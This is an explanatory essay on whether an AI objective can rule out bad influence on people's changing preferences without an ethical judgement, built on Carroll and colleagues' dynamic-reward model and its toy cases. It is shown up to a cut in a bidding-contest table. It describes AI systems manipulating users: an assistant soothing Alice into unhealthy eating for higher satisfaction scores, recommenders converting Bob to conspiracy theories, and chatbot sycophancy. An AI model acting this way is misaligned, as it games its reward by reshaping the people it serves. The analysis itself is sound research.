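# Whether an AI objective can rule out bad influence on people's preferences without an ethical judgement

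## How serving preferences can mean changing them

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want them to. Much of this research equates what people want with their preferences, so a well-aligned assistant is one that does what its user prefers. But people's preferences change, and AI systems now help change them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give the example of a casual listener who becomes an obsessed fan over one weekend of YouTube recommendations. Whether the recommendations served that person's taste or created it depends on whether the preferences from before or after the weekend count, and on which ways of changing them are acceptable. Designers would like to settle this mathematically, by specifying a goal that gives the system no reason to influence people badly, without taking sides on how people ought to live. Whether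 that is possible is disputed, and the dispute begins with how AI systems get their goals.

### Learning a reward function

Google DeepMind (2020) sorts the methods for giving a system a goal into two families. Designers can specify the goal in advance, or the system can learn it from examples of human behaviour or from human feedback. In the learning approach, which researchers call value learning, the AI infers what people want from their behaviour, statements or feedback, so designers need not write the values in. The approach is appealing because writing values in is hard. A machine does what its program tells it to do, and Nate Soares warned that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor" (abstract in *New report*, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2015). Daniel Dewey proposed an early value learning design in 2011, which LessWrong's *Value Learning*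 describes. The machine starts with a pool of possible scoring rules and a probability for each. The probabilities shift as the machine interacts with the world, and it picks the action that scores best on average across the pool.

What most current systems learn is a reward function, meaning a numerical scoring of actions and outcomes. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour: it looks for a scoring under which the things a person did would make sense. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind many chatbots, asks people to compare pairs of outputs, fits a reward function to their answers, and then trains the system to produce outputs that score highly. Both have to allow for human error, and they usually do it with a formula that Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss at length:

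P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, E[U(c)] is how good they expect its results to be on their own scale U, and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows, their probability of picking the best option approaches 1. Given a record of choices, a computer can search for the U that makes the record most likely.

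The formula ignores when each choice was made. Suppose a woman orders salad every day in January and burgers every day in June. One fixed U can fit all her choices only by rating salad and burgers about equally, although she had a firm preference in each month. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses the same problem for moral judgements. If people's answers shift over time, the right target for the AI depends on why they shifted, and a list of choices does not include the reasons.

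The assumption of a fixed reward function is widespread. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. They add that current methods for tuning language models treat those preferences as uniform and static. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that even personalised assistants take the user's currently inferred preferences as the target, and so make no allowance for later changes in the user or in society.

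Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this is harmless for short interactions. Someone who wants a flight booked will probably still want it booked in ten minutes. But over months or years, people adapt to what is available to them, learn, reflect, drift, and sometimes try to change what they care about. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that preferences can also change much faster. Hunger and arousal alter how impatient people are and how they weigh risks, and people often value an option more once they have chosen it. Asking people about their preferences also has an effect. They view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the odds are identical.

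### Alice and her assistant

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the difficulty with the example of Alice, a woman with health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore those instructions and order her fast food.

If the assistant refuses, it honours what Alice asked for when she was thinking about her health but overrules what she is asking for now. This conflict would be easy to resolve if Alice had changed her mind because she learned that the doctor's diagnosis was wrong. The assistant could then aim at what she would want if she knew the facts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this only a partial solution. Preferences can also drift, or change because a person decides to become someone different. The later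 preferences may then be no better informed than the earlier ones, in which case favouring the more informed preferences gives no reason to choose either set.

So far Alice has changed by herself. Carroll and colleagues then suppose that the designers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. The assistant scores poorly when it constantly encourages her to eat vegetables, and better when it soothes her worries about her health, because she enjoys her burgers once she stops worrying. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so the assistant ends up calming her fears and supporting a routine of unhealthy eating, even though nobody told it to change her. At the end Alice is truly satisfied, and a survey of her satisfaction would find nothing wrong, though the Alice who made the first request might be horrified.

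Weighing Alice's earlier wishes against her later ones is like weighing the wishes of different people, which voting theory has long studied. But voters normally exist before the vote, whereas the assistant's conduct helps determine what Alice will later want, and so which wishes there are to weigh.

### A model in which the scoring can change

Researchers usually model an AI that acts step by step as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and one reward function. A policy, written π, is a complete rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over some number of steps H.

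Carroll and colleagues keep this framework but let the reward function move. Their dynamic-reward model (they call it a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP) has five parts:

- S, the possible states s of the outside world;
- Θ, the possible preference states θ of the person;
- A, the actions a open to the AI;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ after the AI takes action a;
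- R_θ(s, a, s′), one reward function for each preference state.

A preference state is everything in a person at a given time that determines how they evaluate what the AI does, including wants, beliefs and moods. The definition is deliberately broad because methods that learn from behaviour do not separate these things. They can read a click on a misleading headline as a preference for misleading headlines, or infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. The transition function T represents influence by making the person's next preference state depend on the AI's action. Any R_θ, the reward function for a preference state θ, can score any step, including steps at which the person is in a different state. For example, a sober person can have firm opinions about who should hold their car keys when they are drunk.

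An objective, written U(ξ), is a rule that scores a whole course of events ξ, and designers build the AI to maximise the expected value of U(ξ). With one fixed reward function, the natural objective is the total reward. In the dynamic-reward model, someone must choose which reward function scores each step, and that choice also determines which changes in the person will raise the AI's score.

Influence needs a point of comparison. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy, π_noop, under which the AI always does nothing (what "nothing" means for a real product is a problem of its own). The way the person's preferences would develop under that policy is the natural baseline. A policy influences the person if it gives the possible sequences of preference states different probabilities from those on the baseline:

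P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

"Influence" is a neutral term here. An AI tutor that gives a child a taste for algebra influences the child, just as a swindler influences a victim. An objective creates an incentive for influence when every optimal policy under it influences the person. This definition covers side effects as well as changes that the system has learned to exploit.

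Each preference state also has its own best policy, the one that maximises the expected sum of R_θ over all H steps with θ held fixed. If some policy is best for every preference state the person could reach, that policy is an obvious candidate for what the AI should do. If no such policy exists, the situation is normatively ambiguous.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The smallest example in the paper has two preference states and two actions. An AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. If it shows him the content, he is a conspiracy theorist ("influenced Bob") at the next step. If it does nothing, he is "natural Bob" at the next step, whatever he was before. He starts out as natural Bob. The outside world has only one state, so it plays no part.

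| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's score per step | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob's score per step | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see the content, even when he has become a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob always wants to see it, even when he has stopped being one. We can compare an AI that influences Bob at each of three steps with one that does nothing at each step.

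| Who does the scoring | Constant influence | Constant inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Natural Bob throughout | −300 | 30 |
| Influenced Bob throughout | 300 | −300 |

The best policy for natural Bob is to do nothing at every step, and the best policy for influenced Bob is to show the content at every step. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

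What Carroll and colleagues call the real-time reward objective scores each step by Bob's state at that step. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to using this objective, because the reward is the user's engagement and each click comes from the user as he is at that moment. The objective can favor turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though it sounds humane to let the person who lives through a moment judge it. The first exposure scores −100, but each later one scores 100 because Bob now likes what he sees. Over H steps, constant influence totals 100H − 200 and inaction totals 10H. Inaction scores higher at two steps, by 20 to 0, but influence scores higher from three steps on, and its lead grows by 90 with each further step.

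A sceptic may object that the scores were chosen to produce this result. If natural Bob thinks becoming a conspiracy theorist is terrible, he should score that first exposure far below −100. Over three steps, any score below −170 would make inaction the better policy. But the longer the horizon, the lower the score would have to be, so natural Bob would have to set it according to how long influenced Bob will be enjoying himself. Carroll and colleagues answer that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, natural Bob could lower his again, and the contest would never end. They chose values that a person in each state might plausibly report if asked, which is roughly what reward learning collects.

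The objection does show that the verdict of 100 against 30 is fragile. But the ambiguity remains whatever the size of the numbers, as long as natural Bob always rates inaction above the content and influenced Bob always rates the content above inaction.

Many people who know MDPs think of a technical repair that still leaves the designer to choose the rewards. It treats Bob's preference state as one more fact about the world and uses a single reward function that takes that state as an input. The designer must decide, for example, what number to enter for "AI shows the content while Bob is natural". Entering −100, natural Bob's own score, and filling in every other entry with the score Bob would give in that preference state is the same as adopting the real-time objective. Any other choice needs a reason, which the enlarged state does not supply. Carroll and colleagues prove that a designer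 can turn any objective in their model into an ordinary MDP by storing the whole history in the state. Since this includes bad objectives, the proof doesn't help the designer choose among them.

### Modelling choices and normative choices

Some of the assumptions in Bob's case are modelling choices. They aim to get the facts right, and evidence can show them to be wrong. The example assumes that one exposure is enough to convert him and that one quiet step brings him back. Real people's preferences surely shift less easily, and a psychologist could find out how much less. But some modelling choices also involve an ethical judgement. If Bob's change came entirely from false beliefs, a modeller might move his beliefs out of his preference state and score everything as a well-informed Bob would. Doing so already takes a position on which Bob's preferences should count.

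A normative choice is one that would remain open if all the facts were in. Bob's case contains normative choices of three kinds.

The formal choices are about how to combine evaluations. The real-time objective adds natural Bob's −100 to influenced Bob's two scores of 100. This assumes that both versions of Bob use the same scale and that a gain at one time can make up for a loss at another. The total of 100 is meaningful only if both assumptions hold, and philosophers have contested both for decades.

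Procedural choices concern which ways of changing preferences are acceptable. A designer might decide that an AI may not change what Bob wants by showing him material he has asked not to see. Influenced Bob's scores would then not count, however high they were. The rule does not depend on a judgement about conspiracy theories, and it would also forbid using the same method to turn Bob into a keen gardener.

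Substantive choices concern which preferences or lives are better. A designer might judge that Bob is worse off as a conspiracy theorist, however he became one. That judgement would count against the outcome even if Bob had formed his beliefs by reading in a public library with no AI involved, whereas the procedural rule would give no grounds for objecting.

A designer might score every step by natural Bob's reward function, which gives −300 for influence and 30 for inaction, because natural Bob came first, because the AI has not tampered with him, or because he is right about conspiracy theories. All three reasons support the same choice for Bob, but they can support different choices for other users. If a user was already a conspiracy theorist when he first switched the system on, and it used whichever preferences came first, it would recommend conspiracy content to him forever.

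Every designer who builds a system to maximise something chooses, knowingly or not, a formal way to combine evaluations, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight of them. A purely formal solution would be attractive because, if choosing the right one were enough to exclude the bad outcomes, a company could build an assistant for Alice or a news feed for Bob without deciding how people may be persuaded or what they should believe. Which of the eight must a designer choose to rule out bad influence?

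## What the comparison of eight objectives shows

For each of the eight objectives, Carroll, Foote and their co-authors found a case in which the best policy under that objective either influences someone in a way that looks bad or avoids influence that looks good. Most of the objectives add up rewards over time and differ mainly in which preference state is used to score those rewards. In the table, θ₀ is the person's preference state at the start, θ_t the state at step t, and θ_H the state at the end.

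| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step (θ_t) | The AI gains by turning people into higher scorers, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end (θ_H), looking back | The AI can shape the judge; converting Bob pays even over a single step |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start (θ₀) | It can lock in early views, or produce a later self who hates the result |
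| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each step without the AI | It gives up on improving on natural development, and can still favour bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but only policies that leave preferences to develop as they would have anyway are allowed | It forbids good influence along with bad, and may leave little except inaction |
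| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | It still permits quick tricks such as clickbait, and makes systems less capable |
| Privileged reward | One preference state that the designer picks as correct (θ*) | Someone has to pick, and the best policy may still push the person away from θ* |
| Unanimous (ParetoUD) | Every preference state the person could reach; each must rate the policy at least as high as inaction | Where the states disagree strongly, inaction may be all that passes |

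Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD are the paper's own proposals. The rest resemble methods that researchers have already built or suggested. Reinforcement learning from human feedback matches two rows, depending on what counts as a step. If a step is one word of a chatbot's answer, the method resembles final reward, because the rater judges the answer after reading all of it. If a step is a whole turn of the conversation, it resembles myopic reward, because training usually rewards only the next answer. Carroll and colleagues warn that these matches rest on simplifying assumptions. Still, the final-reward reading fits sycophancy, a known fault of chatbots, because flattery in an answer changes the rater before they judge it.

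Real-time reward can go wrong even when a person's different selves agree, unlike Bob's. In an example from the paper's appendix, the original self scores inaction at 5 and an intervention by the AI at 0. The intervention produces a self who scores everything 20 points higher, so inaction gets 25 and intervention 20. Both selves would rather the AI did nothing. Yet over three steps, intervening twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while constant inaction earns 15. The AI gets more reward by making the person score more generously, just as a student can get better grades by switching to a teacher who marks generously.

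A myopic AI would avoid much of this trouble, which comes from planning ahead, but it could also favour clickbait. Its objective includes the immediate click on a misleading headline but not the reader's later loss of trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. However, longer horizons can make it optimal to change people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases with two preference states and no way back from the second. If the average score per step after the change is higher than the best average without it, then real-time reward makes the change optimal once the horizon is long enough.

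It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a recommender picks each video by predicted watch time for the whole session, and engineers keep retraining it on the results. If its predictions are accurate enough, it will eventually behave like a system that plans the session in advance.

### The reluctant poet

Initial reward can give an AI a reason to change a person's preferences. It looks like the safest of the simple objectives because later changes in those preferences seem unable to affect the score. Carroll and colleagues show that the AI can still have a reason to cause them with the Writer's Curse, an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

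Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He doesn't pursue it on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and continues only with constant encouragement. The paper puts his misery at −10 per step. The other numbers here are illustrative, and the argument depends only on their order.

| | Derek is not a poet | Derek is a poet |
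|---|---|---|
| Ambitious Derek's score per step | 0 | 10 |
| Disenchanted Derek's score per step | 0 | −10 |

If the assistant encourages Derek at each of four steps, he is not yet a poet at the first step but is one at the other three.

| Who does the scoring | Constant encouragement | Constant inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious Derek throughout (initial reward) | 0 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 0 |
| Derek as he is at each step (real-time reward) | 0 − 10 − 10 − 10 = −30 | 0 |

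Under initial reward, the assistant does best by making Derek a poet and keeping him one. It is rewarded for the poetry, and the change in his preferences is a side effect. Each further step adds 10 to the assistant's score and takes 10 from Derek's own. Even if each step took 1,000 from Derek's score, the assistant's total would still be 30, because the objective doesn't count the scores Derek gives as a disenchanted poet.

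Natural-shifts reward doesn't help Derek. He would have stayed ambitious without the AI, so the objective uses his ambitious evaluations, and the total is again 30. Final reward has an odder best policy, which is to encourage him until the last step and then stop. Derek then drops poetry, recovers his old ambition, and gives his three steps as a poet a total score of 30. If the assistant had kept encouraging him, he would have been miserable when he judged those steps, and the total would have been −30.

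Optimizing for real-time reward leaves Derek in peace but turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and the initial reward objective that protects Bob makes Derek miserable. A designer could use a different objective for each man, but would need a reason to treat them differently.

Derek's case proves that an objective that ignores all later preferences can still make it optimal to change them. Whether the result is bad is open to dispute, because Derek wanted to be a poet knowing that it might not make him happy, and many people would choose an important achievement over contentment. Someone who admires that choice could say that the assistant did right by him. To call the result bad, one must also hold that lasting misery counts against a fulfilled ambition, as Carroll and colleagues do. They find it undesirable for an AI to make someone constantly unhappy for the sake of an early goal that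 no longer fits what the person wants.

### Optimal policies in five examples

An appendix to the paper gives the best policy under every objective for five small examples, including those of Bob and Derek. In a third, a recommender can show a reader news or clickbait, and clickbait brings reward at first but leaves the reader disillusioned. In a fourth, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want to do until she has started. In the last, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than his target, so he drinks one. The AI can raise his target to three or four by making him anxious about dehydration.

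| Objective | Bob | Derek | News reader | Diana | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Show conspiracies | Nothing | News, with clickbait at the last step | Nudge | Nothing |
| Final | Show conspiracies | Encourage until the last step | News | Nudge | Nothing |
| Initial | Nothing | Encourage | Clickbait | Nothing | Raise target to 3 |
| Natural-shifts | Nothing | Encourage | Clickbait | Nothing | Raise target to 3 |
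| Constrained real-time | Nothing | Nothing | News | Nothing | Nothing |
| Myopic | Nothing, unless he is already influenced | Encourage | Clickbait, until the reader is disillusioned | Nothing while she is tired | Raise target to 4 |
| Privileged | Depends on which Bob | Depends on which Derek | Depends on which reader | Depends on which Diana | Raise target to 3 or 4 |
| ParetoUD | Nothing | Nothing | News | Nothing | Raise target to 3 |

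Charlie's result under initial reward repeats Derek's problem in a more absurd form. Charlie initially wanted to drink two units, and the surest way to make him do that is to frighten him into aiming for three. He then drinks two and feels like a failure because he missed his new target.

Carroll and colleagues also marked the policies as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess. Six of the objectives have at least one policy marked clearly undesirable. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD have none, but constrained real-time reward recommends inaction in all five examples and ParetoUD in four. ParetoUD's exception is Charlie's water target, which Carroll and colleagues found hard to assess. These counts include showing news as inaction because they treat news as the recommender's default, a choice they call "somewhat arbitrary".

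Two features of the table limit what can be concluded from it. Where several policies tied for best, the table lists the one that looked worst, so an entry may show what an objective permits rather than what it requires. The marks are also ethical judgements. The paper describes each one as "a normative call" and acknowledges that readers may object to the choices. Saying that an objective fails Derek requires a view about what should happen to him, and no calculation in the table supplies that view. A committed defender of real-time reward could argue that the Bob who was shown conspiracies ended up happier.

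### What toy examples can prove

A sceptic might object that the examples prove little about real assistants, because they are tiny and their numbers are invented. Carroll and colleagues reply that they needed only to prove that failures exist. The examples are enough for that, because one coherent counterexample, however artificial, refutes the belief that initial reward can never give an AI reason to change people.

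At a reviewer's suggestion, they also analysed a less abstract case, the video game Overcooked, in which a robot and a human cook together. The human player at first enjoys only delivering finished soups, but each task she does makes her like it more. Putting one onion in the pot, for example, moves her preference halfway towards onions. Every soup takes three onions and one plate, so a player who loves onions has more to enjoy. Under real-time reward, the robot has an incentive to block the plates until she gives up and turns to onions. Under initial reward, it has an incentive to keep her from ever putting an onion in a pot, because she might come to like it. The incentives to influence her therefore remain even when no single step changes her preferences completely.

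The reply works less well against the two conservative objectives. They are criticised as impractical because they would often leave an AI with nothing to do, and five examples cannot show how often that would happen. In all five, every action except the default changes the person, so an objective that forbids influence allows only the default. Real assistants also do tasks that seem less likely to influence preferences, such as booking flights and fixing spreadsheets. However, a preference state includes beliefs and moods, and few useful services leave both exactly as they would have been. The strict constraint might therefore be even more restrictive in practice than in the examples.

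Toy examples also cannot show how often the permissive objectives would do harm. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies, so influence can build on itself, as it does with Bob. It adds that such spirals do not always escalate. Carroll and colleagues cite sycophancy and clickbait as documented behaviour that fits their analysis, and they call for studies with real human data. The examples give a company reason not to trust a guarantee, but it would need those studies to learn which objective would do the least damage among its users.

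### A three-way trade-off

Counterexamples to eight objectives don't prove that every objective fails, so Carroll and colleagues are right to conclude only that a straightforward solution "may not exist" in the paper's abstract. In another version of the abstract, on the conference's website, they call the current alignment paradigm "ill-posed". With this stronger word they make a different criticism, which is that methods that assume a single fixed reward function don't specify which of a person's changing preferences to serve. This criticism would still apply to those methods even if someone found a ninth objective that worked perfectly.

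An objective can avoid bad influence by rewarding only inaction, so a theorem that no objective can avoid it would be false. For example, an objective could give a score of 1 to any course of events in which the AI does nothing, and 0 to all others. The best policy is then inaction, which by definition influences nobody. Kanwal and Tran draw a similar lesson from ParetoUD, arguing that robustness alone "collapses alignment into triviality" unless designers add some standard for judging preference change.

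An objective can easily avoid bad influence if it may forbid good influence too. Suppose an AI could influence someone in some good ways and some bad ones. An objective that permits none of the bad influence must either forbid some of the good as well or tell the two apart exactly. If people's own evaluations contain the information needed to tell them apart, a clever enough formula might extract it. If they don't, the designer has to permit some bad influence, forgo some good influence, or bring in a judgement from outside the preference data.

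Most of that argument is logic, but the claim that the preference data do not contain the answer needs evidence. The eight failed attempts are some evidence for it, but not proof. Carroll and colleagues describe the trade-off as a choice between adding value conservatively, at the risk of favouring inaction, and making difficult normative calls, at the risk of causing bad influence. A designer can also risk causing bad influence without making any normative call. For example, someone who builds a recommender to maximise clicks may never have thought about which changes in its users are acceptable.

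A candidate outside the eight shows how the outside judgement can enter unnoticed, through a choice of weights. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed that people whose values will change should decide by a weighted average of their different selves' evaluations. If natural Bob gets a weight of w and influenced Bob gets 1 − w, then with the scores from Bob's example, each step of conspiracy content is worth 100 − 200w and each step of inaction is worth 110w − 100. Inaction wins only if w is above 20/31, or about 65%. Equal weights, which sound fair, would have the AI convert him. The formula accepts any weight, and the two Bobs' scores don't determine which is right. Carroll and colleagues also question how anyone would choose the weights in practice.

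### Why a better reward function is not the missing piece

One might suspect that the trouble lies in the language of rewards, and that a fixed reward function is too crude to express the right answer. The paper's reduction theorem rules this out. For any objective that scores whole courses of events, there is an ordinary MDP, with one fixed reward function, that has exactly the same optimal policies. The construction takes three steps:

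1. Expand each state to include the full record so far: every earlier state of the world, every preference state and every action.
2. Set the reward to 0 at every step except the last.
3. At the last step, pay out U(ξ), the score that the objective gives to the whole record.

The total reward in the new problem is then U(ξ), so any policy that maximises one also maximises the other. This proof does not directly cover the constrained objective and ParetoUD, because they set conditions on a policy as a whole instead of scoring single courses of events.

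The theorem also implies that every objective has a reward function if that function may depend on the whole history. This weakens the hope that every person has one true reward function that better learning methods will eventually find. For example, suppose Derek spends three steps as a poet under constant encouragement. A designer who has adopted initial reward enters 30 for this history at the last step, while a designer who has adopted real-time reward enters −30. Both have a well-formed MDP that a standard algorithm can solve.

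The designer could not choose between them by collecting more data about Derek. Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the designer knows how each version of a person scores everything, and how each action would change the person. They argue that this unrealistic assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with no uncertainty about people's preferences. The designer knows that ambitious Derek rates the poet's life at 10 and disenchanted Derek rates it at −10, but still has to decide which number to enter.

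## Two cases with the same structure and opposite verdicts

Carroll and colleagues offer an argument that would apply to any new objective as well as the eight that failed, because it doesn't depend on the details of any objective. It compares Bob with Diana, the tired woman on her couch.

Diana's AI trainer can nudge her to work out, or it can do nothing. A nudge leaves her energised at the next step, and doing nothing leaves her tired. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once energised she does, even for times when she will be tired again and won't welcome them. Carroll and colleagues give her the same scores as Bob.

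| | Bob | Diana |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Natural | Tired |
| Other state | Influenced | Energised |
| What the AI can do besides nothing | Show conspiracy content | Nudge her to exercise |
| Next state if the AI does nothing | Natural | Tired |
| Next state if the AI acts | Influenced | Energised |
| Starting self's scores for inaction and action | 10 and −100 | 10 and −100 |
| Other self's scores for inaction and action | −100 and 100 | −100 and 100 |

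The two columns differ only in their words. Yet many people would approve of the trainer and condemn the recommender. The argument runs as follows:

1. The AI ought to behave differently in the two cases: it should nudge Diana and should not show Bob conspiracy content.
2. The two cases have the same formal description.
3. An objective defined only over that description ranks matching policies in the same way in both cases.
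4. Therefore any such objective goes wrong in at least one of them.

An objective that rates both policies equally also fails, because it permits the bad one. As the argument predicts, each of the eight objectives has the same best policy for Diana as for Bob, apart from the names.

Carroll and colleagues call this an unidentifiability result, meaning that the available information fits more than one answer. Even if there is only one right way to treat Bob and one right way to treat Diana, the mathematics of their cases may not show what it is. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a single model in which the AI starts at random in either situation, so the same objective has to work for both.

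### Should the trainer nudge her?

The case for nudging Diana is that her energised self may be the better judge of what she wants. Carroll and colleagues assume this only for the sake of argument. They acknowledge that the nudge may be paternalistic, because tired Diana could be right that she doesn't want to be bothered. They rate leaving her alone as more or less desirable and nudging her as hard to assess. By those ratings, an objective that recommends inaction for both Bob and Diana makes no clear mistake, so this pair of cases doesn't prove the point.

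Some people would object to the nudge on principle. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that takes a position and tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions.

But the argument needs only one matching pair with different verdicts, and the pair doesn't have to include Diana. Suppose a man recovering from knee surgery dreads his exercises, and an assistant reminds him to do them. He resents each reminder before the session and is grateful afterward. Someone who would leave Diana on her couch might still want the assistant to remind this man. To reject the first premise altogether, they would have to hold that a person's present unwillingness should decide every such case. That position is consistent, but it is a rule about whose wishes should prevail, and it doesn't follow from the scores.

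Philosophers have found similar pairs of cases that don't involve AI. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses what the philosopher Elizabeth Harman calls "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. On a cold night, he would rather stay on the sofa with tea and a book, but he goes for a run because he will be glad afterwards that he did. That seems sensible. In another of his examples, a woman called Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now instead of waiting three months, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. She would love that child and be glad she hadn't waited, but this seems a bad reason not to wait.

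Deborah's case does not match the run exactly, since one might object to her choice for the child's sake. Pettigrew's example of a nudge towards parenthood partly avoids this problem. A government steers a contentedly childless person into adopting, the person bonds with the child, and afterwards they are glad of the nudge. Pettigrew still thinks the nudge was illegitimate. Like the runner, this person was reluctant before and glad after, so that pattern cannot be what makes the run sensible.

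One could also reject the first premise by denying that these cases have right answers. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone who would prefer to be single if married and married if single. If preferences set the standard for what is good for a person, this person's standard changes with the choice it is supposed to guide. Diana's standard also changes with her choice, though she would approve of either choice after making it. So perhaps neither choice is better for her.

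If so, no objective can get Diana's case wrong, and the argument as stated fails. A weaker version still holds, and it doesn't assume that either case has a right answer. If a designer wants the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, for whatever reason, an objective that uses only their scores and the way their preferences change cannot produce that behaviour.

### Would they really give the same scores?

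Real people might well give different numbers. Diana probably minds a nudge less than Bob minds conspiracy content. If her tired self scores it at −5 instead of −100, one formula can produce both of the expected verdicts. Under Pettigrew's weighted average of selves, with a weight of 0.8 on the starting self and 0.2 on the other, the totals per step are:

| | AI acts | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
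| Bob | −60 | −12 |
| Diana, who minds a little | 16 | −12 |

The formula now leaves Bob alone and nudges Diana because of how strongly each of them minds, which could easily be the other way round. A Diana who hates being bothered might report −100, and a Bob who finds conspiracy theories merely tedious might report −5. The same formula would then convert Bob and leave Diana alone. Most people who object to Bob's conversion would still object if they learned that he had only mildly disliked the material.

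Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that reward learning would produce the same or very similar numbers in settings that people judge in opposite ways. They do not measure how often this happens.

A more serious difficulty is that the model leaves things out. Diana may have installed the trainer because she wanted someone to push her, while Bob didn't ask for any such influence. Exercise is usually good for people's health, and the conspiracy theories are presumably false. Carroll and colleagues concede that their result depends partly on this incompleteness. One could object that a model is faulty if it omits anything relevant to the verdict. They reply that including everything relevant, especially as rewards, is very hard in practice. That is a good reason to doubt that engineers will solve the problem by adding detail, but in giving it they concede that the two people might differ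 in relevant ways even though their models match.

The importance of this concession depends on the missing detail. If the designer adds the truth of the material or its effect on health, the objective no longer relies on preferences alone, which is the argument's conclusion. Consent looks more like preference data, because it records what Diana wanted when she installed the app. But Diana wants something else now that she is tired, and the record doesn't establish that her earlier wish should take priority.

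The best candidate is richer information about people's preferences, including their wishes about what they want. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such wishes only indirectly. Tired Diana's −100 rates the nudge, and she cannot separately rate becoming someone who likes exercise. Kanwal and Tran propose a preference state with several layers, from momentary urges through practical goals and identity to lasting values. Such a model could distinguish the two cases, because tired Diana might value fitness while dreading the workout, whereas nothing in natural Bob favours conspiracy theories.

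However, a new pair of cases can match on the richer model too. Suppose a man raised in a strict sect is drawn to forbidden books. In the moment he wants to read them, but his identity and lasting values favour obedience, and he wishes his doubts would go away. An AI that nudges him back to obedience would support his deeper preferences against his passing urges, as the trainer does for Diana. Many people who approve of the trainer would be uneasy about this. They might point to how he acquired his values or to what he will lose by obeying, and neither appears in a list of his current preferences at any depth.

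This extends the argument but doesn't complete it, because each richer model needs a new pair of cases, and Carroll and colleagues have no proof that one will always exist. Even if a sufficiently detailed record of a person's preferences could separate every case that ought to be separated, someone would still have to say which parts of the record justify which treatment.

### Using names in the objective

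The third premise applies only to objectives that ignore the names of the states, and the mathematics doesn't require an objective to ignore them. A designer could write an objective that uses natural Bob's scores for Bob and energised Diana's for Diana, and it would give both expected verdicts.

Carroll and colleagues accept that such an ad hoc objective is easy to pick for small examples, but they doubt that anyone could pick one for an open-ended system. Whatever a social media feed shows its users will influence them, perhaps towards a hobby, a holiday destination or a political party, and the designer would need a verdict on each kind of influence. This is also a practical reply. The logical reply is that an objective with names in it can treat Bob and Diana differently because somebody has already decided that "energised" is a state to trust and "influenced" is not. Economists who model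 one person as several selves have to make the same decision. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, ask which self has normative authority.

Treating the preference state as part of the world state failed to settle Bob's case, and it doesn't separate his case from Diana's either. If the designer uses each self's own scores as the rewards, the two cases still match. To separate them, the designer must enter a number that at least one of the people didn't give, such as 50 for nudging Diana when she is tired, when tired Diana's own score was −100.

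Enlarging the state also doesn't settle which self should score a step that changes the person. Usually the self before the change scores it, so the first exposure scores −100. A designer could just as well use the self after the change, because the new preference state is also part of the record. The first exposure then scores 100, and the AI gains by converting Bob even if it acts only once. Carroll and colleagues describe the choice of the earlier self as arbitrary.

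### A bidding contest between selves

Under the real-time objective, natural Bob might try to protect himself by giving the first exposure a lower score, but influenced Bob could respond in kind. Over three steps, the contest might go like this:

| Who has just changed his score | First exposure | Each later exposure | Total for influence | Total for inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | −100 | 100 | 100 | 30 |
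| Natural Bob | −171 | 100 | 29 | 30 |
| Influenced Bob | −171 | 101 | 31 | 30 |
| Natural Bob | −173 | 101 | 29 | 30 |
| Influenced Bob | −173 | 102 | 31 | 30 |

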